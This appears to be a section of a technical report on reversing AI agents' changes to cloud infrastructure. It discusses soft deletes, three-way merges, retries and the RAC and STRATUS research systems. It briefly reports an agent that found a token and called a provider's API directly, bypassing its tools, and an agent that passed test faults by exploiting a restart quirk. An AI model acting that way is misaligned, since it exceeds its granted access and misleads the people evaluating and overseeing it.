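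The draft labels cover 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, 115 are in R4. These labels are judgments, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, the ratings matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools and were stricter for 67. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it.

### Creating an inverse in advance

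Providers and developers can make a destructive operation reversible if they arrange it before the call. Each method has a price and a deadline:

| Method | What reverses the call | Time limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | An undelete call | 48 hours for Railway volumes, 30 days for Google service accounts | Storage of the deleted resource |
| Waiting period | A call that cancels the deletion | 7 to 30 days for AWS KMS keys | Programs can't use the key while it waits |
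| Deletion deferred until a commit | Removing the "deleted" mark | Until the administrator commits | The full price of the resource |
| Undo information from the API | An undo routine at the provider | Whatever the API specifies | Developers must write and maintain each routine |

Google's API design guidance includes a standard form of soft delete, AIP-164, with a matching undelete operation and a field that can give the time when the provider will permanently remove the resource. Keeping a deleted resource a little longer usually costs little. If a disk costs $8 a month, another week costs less than $2. The workplace software company Atlassian promised soft deletes across all its systems after it deleted customers' data by mistake.

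Many services let users purge a soft-deleted resource early, because a company sometimes wants data gone, for instance when a customer asks for its deletion. An agent with permission to purge can still destroy the data, so the company should withhold that permission.

A waiting period protects a key differently, because the key stops working as soon as the wait begins. If programs still need the key, the resulting outage alerts people while they can still cancel. Fortanix's *Key Undo Policy* describes a comparable option in a commercial key manager, which lets customers set a period for undoing sensitive key operations.

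Weber and colleagues' undo tool works without the provider's cooperation. It only marks a resource as deleted until the administrator commits. If the agent had made call F through such a tool, `aws-rollback` would have removed the mark and the disk would have been untouched. But the tool covers only calls that go through it, and PocketOS's agent would have bypassed it, because that agent found a token and called Railway's API directly. A soft delete at the provider also covers direct calls, since it applies to every caller.

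*NaSh* (Gyawali, Achalla and colleagues, 2025) proposes building undo into APIs more generally. NaSh is a design for a command line that takes instructions in ordinary language. For local files, it saves the old version of everything a command changes and can discard the oldest versions when disk space runs short. Remote calls are harder to undo because the old state is on someone else's computer. For these, developers would write an undo routine for each operation where one is possible, and every response would include an "undo context" with the deadline for undoing the operation and the information needed to start.

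When one service calls several others, it would combine their limits. If one request deletes a disk that is recoverable for 48 hours, a key recoverable for 7 days and an account recoverable for 30 days, the whole request can be undone for

min(48 hours, 7 days, 30 days) = 48 hours.

Gyawali and colleagues acknowledge that some operations would have no undo, and that a cloud provider might reverse an action without refunding the payment. Their proposal would still fix the problem with call F's log entry if the provider logged the response, because the entry would then show whether the deletion was reversible, until when, and how.

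A recovery window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes and Grigorev contacted AWS within about an hour, so 48 hours would have been more than enough for both. The disk in call F wasn't attached to any server, so it may be months before anyone notices that it's gone.

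## Running inverse calls on a system that has since changed

An inverse call with the right operation and arguments can still do harm, because people and automation keep changing the account after the agent has finished. For example, Call B started a server. If a colleague has since installed a database on it, `TerminateInstances` removes the server as intended but also destroys the colleague's data.

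Software teams have the same problem when they roll back code. Going back to the last good version of a program may also remove bug fixes and security patches that others have added since. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" in *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google uses AI to operate its services. They expect it to get worse as AI tools produce more code, and recommend switching off the faulty feature or writing a new fix instead. An inverse call also targets a single change, but the engineer still has to check for later changes before running it.

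### Comparing the live resource with what the agent left

The check involves three states of the resource: before the agent's call, just after it, and now.

1. Work out what the agent's call left, using its log entry and earlier ones.
2. Read the live resource.
3. If it is still as the agent left it, run the inverse call.
4. If someone has already reversed the agent's change, do nothing.
5. If later changes affect only other parts of the resource, reverse the agent's part and keep the rest.
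6. If a later change affects the same part, ask a person, ideally whoever made it. The audit log should identify them.

Call A opened port 22 to the whole internet. Suppose the firewall previously had one rule, which admitted web traffic on port 443:

| Rules in the firewall now | What has happened since | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 443 from anywhere, 22 from anywhere | Nothing | Remove the port 22 rule |
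| 443 from anywhere | Someone removed the agent's rule | None |
| 443 from anywhere, 22 from anywhere, 5432 from 10.0.0.0/8 | A colleague added a database rule | Remove the port 22 rule and keep the database rule |
| 443 from anywhere, 22 from 203.0.113.0/24 | A colleague narrowed the agent's rule to the office network | Ask the colleague |

The same logic works for any resource with separate settings. For one setting, let *o* be its value before the agent's call, *a* its value after the call and *l* its live value. The value to write is

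- *l*, if *o* = *a*, because the agent didn't change this setting
- *o*, if *l* = *a*, because nobody has changed it since
- *o*, if *l* = *o*, because someone has already put it back

In any other case, the changes conflict and a person has to decide. Programmers call this method a three-way merge. For an IAM policy, the engineer can treat each statement as a setting, but `PutRolePolicy` replaces the whole policy, so they have to send the complete merged version.

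A program that checks for later changes by comparing the text of the logged request with the live rule can report a change that nobody made. For example, if a caller asks for the address range 100.68.0.18/18, AWS stores it as 100.68.0.0/18, which covers the same addresses.

Deleting a firewall rule by its identifier is convenient, but AWS lets customers edit a rule without changing its identifier. The rule `sgr-0aaa` may now be the colleague's narrower one, and deleting it would lock staff out. A call that specifies the agent's rule in full is safer here because AWS removes only a rule that matches exactly.

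The merge misses some conflicts. Suppose the firewall originally allowed connections to port 22 from the office. The agent opened the port to everyone, and a colleague then deleted the office rule because it seemed redundant. The two changes affect different rules, so the merge removes the agent's rule and keeps the colleague's deletion, and nobody can log in. An engineer can catch this by reading every later log entry for the firewall, including those that don't touch the agent's rule.

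With call B, even a careful comparison may find nothing, because the server's type, network and disks can be exactly as the agent left them while the colleague's database gains data. Unless the owner is certain that the server is unused, it's better to stop it for a week or two before terminating it. Anyone who depends on it will probably complain, and the engineer can start it again, though stopping it erases any temporary disks.

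A colleague can also change a policy between the engineer's read and write. Google's etag check protects access policies against this, but `PutRolePolicy` has no equivalent. The engineer should therefore pause any automation that edits the policy and reread it immediately before writing.

### Experiments with files, databases and code

Waghmare and Sufi tested how later changes affect a reversal. In their file experiment, an agent edited a text file, someone else sometimes edited it afterwards, and a program then tried to reverse the agent's edit. They used four versions of the file, four situations and three methods of reversal, which gave 48 observations. Each cell below covers four of them:

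| Situation | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if unchanged since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restored the file | Restored the file | Restored the file |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| Later edit to the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
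| No saved copy of the old file | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

Restoring the whole file erased the other person's work in all eight cases that included any. Only the merge reversed the agent's edit and kept the later one, and it did so in four of those eight cases. Waghmare and Sufi constructed the cases deliberately, so the counts describe how each method behaves but don't measure how often conflicts occur in practice.

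In a test with the database program SQLite, an agent created a table and another user then added a row to it. Dropping the table, the obvious way to reverse the agent's call, also deleted that row. The database then matched its state before the call, so a program that checked only for that match would have reported success. A program that first checked for newly added rows left the table in place.

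Reversing a change to a single row worked better, because the reversal could include a condition. In a constructed example, an agent has changed a server's size from "large" to "small" in a company's inventory:

```
UPDATE servers SET size = 'large'
WHERE id = 7 AND size = 'small'
```

If someone has since set the size to "medium", the condition fails and the command changes nothing. In the experiments, these conditional updates restored the old value when the later edit was to a different row and made no change when it was to the same row.

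In an experiment with Git, which records successive versions of code, the agent saved a version and another contributor then saved one on top. The undo command went back one version, so it removed the contributor's version from the branch and left the agent's in place. AWS Secrets Manager can cause a similar error because it labels the version before the current one as "previous". If a colleague has stored a new password since the agent's mistake, the "previous" version is the agent's wrong password. The engineer should therefore specify versions by their identifiers.

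In all these tests, each change finished before the next one began. Waghmare and Sufi did not test changes made during the reversal.

### Rewind, repair and replay

An inverse call removes one change and leaves later work where it is. A much older design goes back in time and then repeats the later work. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built it for an email server, to help administrators recover from their own mistakes. It has three steps:

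1. **Rewind:** restore everything on the server's disks, including the operating system, to a point before the mistake.
2. **Repair:** fix the cause, with no restrictions on what the administrator may change.
3. **Replay:** repeat the users' later actions on the repaired server.

Suppose an administrator misconfigures a spam filter and the server loses legitimate mail for a day. An inverse call would correct the setting, but that would save only future mail. Rewinding the server and replaying the day's deliveries through the corrected filter would also recover the lost messages.

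The replay has to repeat the users' requests, because copying the original results would bring the damage back. A program between the users and the server therefore records each request as a "verb", such as an instruction to delete a particular message, along with any context needed to repeat the request later. For example, the program converts relative times into absolute ones.

Replaying events can confuse people who saw the original version. If the repaired filter blocks a message that a user has already read, the message disappears from the mailbox. Brown and Patterson compare this to a time travel paradox, and their system tracks what users have seen so it can compensate for the differences.

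AWS customers can restore a disk from a snapshot, but no API call returns a whole account to an earlier state. CloudTrail records requests, as the verb log does, but it would be a poor source for a replay because it masks some values, omits most data calls by default and doesn't deliver entries in order. Replaying a `RunInstances` call would also create a server with a new identifier, so every later request containing the old one would need editing. Rewinding and replaying is more practical for a single database with its own log of changes, especially when nobody knows how far the damage has spread.

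### Permission to make the inverse call

AWS usually requires separate permissions to make a change and to reverse it, so an identity that can call `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress` can't necessarily call `RevokeSecurityGroupIngress`. `PutRolePolicy`, which reverses call D, is particularly sensitive because anyone who can use it without restriction can give a role any permissions.

The engineer can test permissions for EC2 calls in advance with a dry run. AWS returns `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. Testing every EC2 call in the plan before running any of them is worthwhile because the engineer could otherwise cause an outage by stopping a server to restore its machine type, only to find that the next call isn't allowed.

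The reversal should run under its own identity. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a rule at Google that agents have identities separate from those of human users and receive only the access they need, when they need it. A separate identity also helps keep a second run of the reversal program from undoing the first. CloudTrail logs the inverse calls too, so if they carry the agent's identity, the program could mistake them for the agent's work.

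### Timeouts and partial failure

A call that times out may or may not have worked. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* explains that a request usually returns before AWS has finished the work, and that the operation can still fail afterwards. Whether the engineer can safely repeat a call depends on the operation:

| Inverse or repair call | If the first attempt worked, a second one |
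|---|---|
| `TerminateInstances` | Has no further effect |
| `AssociateAddress`, with the same address and server | Has no further effect |
| `RevokeSecurityGroupIngress`, with a full description of the rule | Returns an error, or only a list of unmatched rules in the default network |
| `PutRolePolicy` | Writes the same text again, over anything newer |
| `AllocateAddress` | May reserve a second address |

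AWS lists the first two as "idempotent" by default, meaning that repeating them is harmless. The firewall call can return `InvalidPermission.NotFound`. After a timeout, this error probably means that the first attempt removed the rule, but the engineer may instead have described the rule wrongly. Reading the firewall's rules again shows which happened.

A retry can also overwrite a later change. If `PutRolePolicy` times out and the program tries again an hour later, a colleague may have edited the policy in the meantime. The program should repeat the comparison with the live resource before each retry.

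If an inverse call fails permanently, the session is left partly reversed. CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, can get stuck this way. AWS's *Continue rolling back an update* gives the example of a failed update that has to return to an older database that someone has deleted outside CloudFormation. The rollback fails, and the customer can't update the affected group of resources until it is back in a working state.

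A program that runs inverse calls should save the status of each one so that it can resume where it stopped. If a call fails, the program can still run the calls that don't depend on it. For example, if it fails to rebuild the web server from call E, it should still close port 22.

### When infrastructure code brings the change back

Redeploying infrastructure code can undo a successful reversal. Suppose the agent opened port 22 by editing a CloudFormation template, the file that describes the desired setup. If an engineer closes the port with an API call but doesn't correct the template, a later deployment may open it again.

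Whether that happens depends on what the deployment compares. A standard CloudFormation preview compares the new template with the last one deployed (AWS, 2025), so it finds no difference if both include port 22. The "drift-aware" change sets that AWS introduced in November 2025 also read the live resource, so one of these would detect the missing rule and restore it. The engineer should therefore correct the template before closing the port, and make sure that no deployment with the old template is still waiting to run.

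If the template never included the agent's change, redeploying the template can reverse it. But AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* explains that the deployment makes every supported resource in the group match the template, so it can also remove a colleague's emergency fix. The preview marks these overwrites, and the engineer can keep the fix by adding it to the template.

The deployment leaves alone values that AWS services manage, such as the current size of a scaling group, unless the customer has changed them in the template. For passwords and other values that CloudFormation can't read back, it relies on the last deployed value, so it could miss an agent's change.

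### Checking the result

AWS warns that a change to a security group may take a moment to reach the servers behind it. When the engineer reads the group to confirm that the agent's rule is gone, they should also check that later changes are still there. Comparing the group only with its old state won't show this. In the database rule example, the firewall should end up with ports 443 and 5432 open, so it would be wrong if it matched its state before the session.

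A correct configuration doesn't prove that the service works. After reversing call D, the engineer should run the program that reads the invoices. After rebuilding the web server, they should load a page from it. It's also worth reading the resources again after the next infrastructure deployment.

### RAC: pairing each tool with its compensation

Some developers have the agent's own software keep a log designed for reversal, so they don't have to reconstruct calls from provider logs. RAC, from Perera and colleagues, logs each tool call's inputs and outputs, with a status that changes from "pending" to "completed" or "failed".

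A developer can configure the agent with a list of compensating tools and rules for finding their arguments, or a tool's author can name the compensating tool in the tool's description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to work them out. To undo a task, RAC uses the log to build a graph of the completed calls, then compensates each call before the calls it relied on.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent and with SagaLLM, which plans the whole task and its compensations in advance. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model unless stated otherwise. The customer service tests count a task as successful if the agent completes it or properly declines it without leaving side effects. The last three rows are tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention:

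| Test | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail customer service | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom customer service | 45% | 100% | 99% |
| Telecom tasks actually completed | 1% | 2% | 99% |
| Scheduling, with a temporary machine breakdown | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Scheduling, with a permanent breakdown | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
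| Three flight bookings, the last of which always fails | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

RAC's clearest advantage is in the telecom tasks, which SagaLLM almost always declined.

Perera and colleagues report that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better than SagaLLM, or more, in running time and in tokens, the units of text that determine a model's cost. RAC saves time and tokens by handling only failures that happen, whereas SagaLLM plans for many that don't and sometimes gets stuck replanning. In the task with a temporary breakdown, RAC used 9,000 tokens and 18 seconds, against SagaLLM's 71,000 tokens and 532 seconds. But RAC used more tokens than SagaLLM on the telecom tasks (176,000 against 100,000) and the flight bookings (189,000 against 95,000). Perera and colleagues tested a modified version of SagaLLM because the published code failed when they ran it.

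The flight task is the closest to reversing an agent's session, because the agent has to cancel two completed bookings after the third fails. RAC did this in two of three runs, but in none of three with the more advanced GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues attribute the worse results to hallucinations. They don't report running this task with hand-picked compensations, which might have shown whether the errors came from the pairing of actions with compensations.

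RAC assumes that a tool without a known compensation has no side effects, which is convenient for harmless tools. Perera and colleagues point out that no tool can "unprint" a line of text, and that raising an error for every tool without a known compensation would interrupt normal work. They suggest letting the user decide, or asking a language model whether the tool has side effects.

In the constructed session, RAC would skip the deleted disk from call F and could still report a complete rollback. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats an unrecognised call as irreversible, which is safer.

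RAC's published procedure runs the compensations without reading the live resources first, so it could erase later changes. It stops at the first compensation that fails, so the remaining ones never run. It always reverses the whole task, even if only one call was wrong.

### STRATUS: saving the state before each action

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in services running on Kubernetes. One agent makes repairs and another undoes them. Before each change, the software saves the state of the affected resource on a stack. If the repair fails, the undo agent restores each saved state, starting with the most recent.

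Reversing a change is simpler on Kubernetes than on AWS. Users describe the state they want a resource to be in and Kubernetes works towards it, so resubmitting an old description is often enough. STRATUS rejects actions it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by scoring the system's condition:

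*μ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive. STRATUS keeps a repair of up to 20 commands if the score afterwards is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes it. In one of the paper's examples, a bad software image raises the score from 15 to 30, so the undo agent restores the earlier state, which scored 15. The score may rise during a repair, since a machine often has to go offline before it can recover.

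Undoing failed repairs made a large difference in tests on 13 simulated faults with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Version | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| STRATUS with undo and retry | 9 of 13 |
| STRATUS with retry but no undo | 3 of 13 |
| STRATUS with a single attempt | 2 of 13 |
| Best other agent tested | 6 of 13 |

Without undo, each new attempt started with the damage left by the last one. The full system averaged 812 seconds and $0.88 per fault, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for the best other agent. On a second set of 18 faults it repaired half, but in eight cases it exploited a quirk of the test, in which restarting the failing program made the fault disappear. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would presumably get more repairs right the first time, leaving less for the undo agent to do.

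The 2026 research review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* recommends safety properties that allow agent actions to be rolled back, and its only example is STRATUS.

The score would miss much of the damage in the constructed session. Opening port 22 in call A triggers no alert and breaks no machine, so STRATUS would keep the change. STRATUS also relies on nobody else making changes. Its lock lets only one of its own agents write at a time, but STRATUS has no protection against other writers, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. In a shared account, restoring a saved state could erase a colleague's work, just as restoring a whole file did in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments.

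### Combining the agent's log with the provider's

Logs kept by an agent's software have information that provider audit entries often lack, and the reverse is also true:

| Information | Provider's audit log | Log kept by the agent's software |
|---|---|---|
| Secret values the agent sent | Masked or omitted | Present, unless the software masks them |
| Data the agent read | CloudTrail omits it | Present in RAC's log |
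| State before a change | Seldom complete | Saved by STRATUS; in RAC's log only if a tool returned it |
| How to reverse the call | Absent | RAC stores or looks up a paired tool |
| Which calls belonged to one task | Often unclear | Recorded by task or agent |
| Changes by colleagues and other software | Present, if the provider logs that kind of call | Absent |
| Calls that bypass the agent's usual tools | Present, if the provider logs that kind of call | Absent |

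An engineer with both logs can take the old values from the agent's log and check the provider's log for later changes. AWS puts the same request ID in each response and its CloudTrail entry, so if the agent's software saves that ID, the engineer can match the two logs call by call. If CloudTrail shows a change under the agent's identity that isn't in the agent's log, it is worth checking closely, because the agent may have made it outside its usual tools, as the PocketOS agent did when it used a token it had found.
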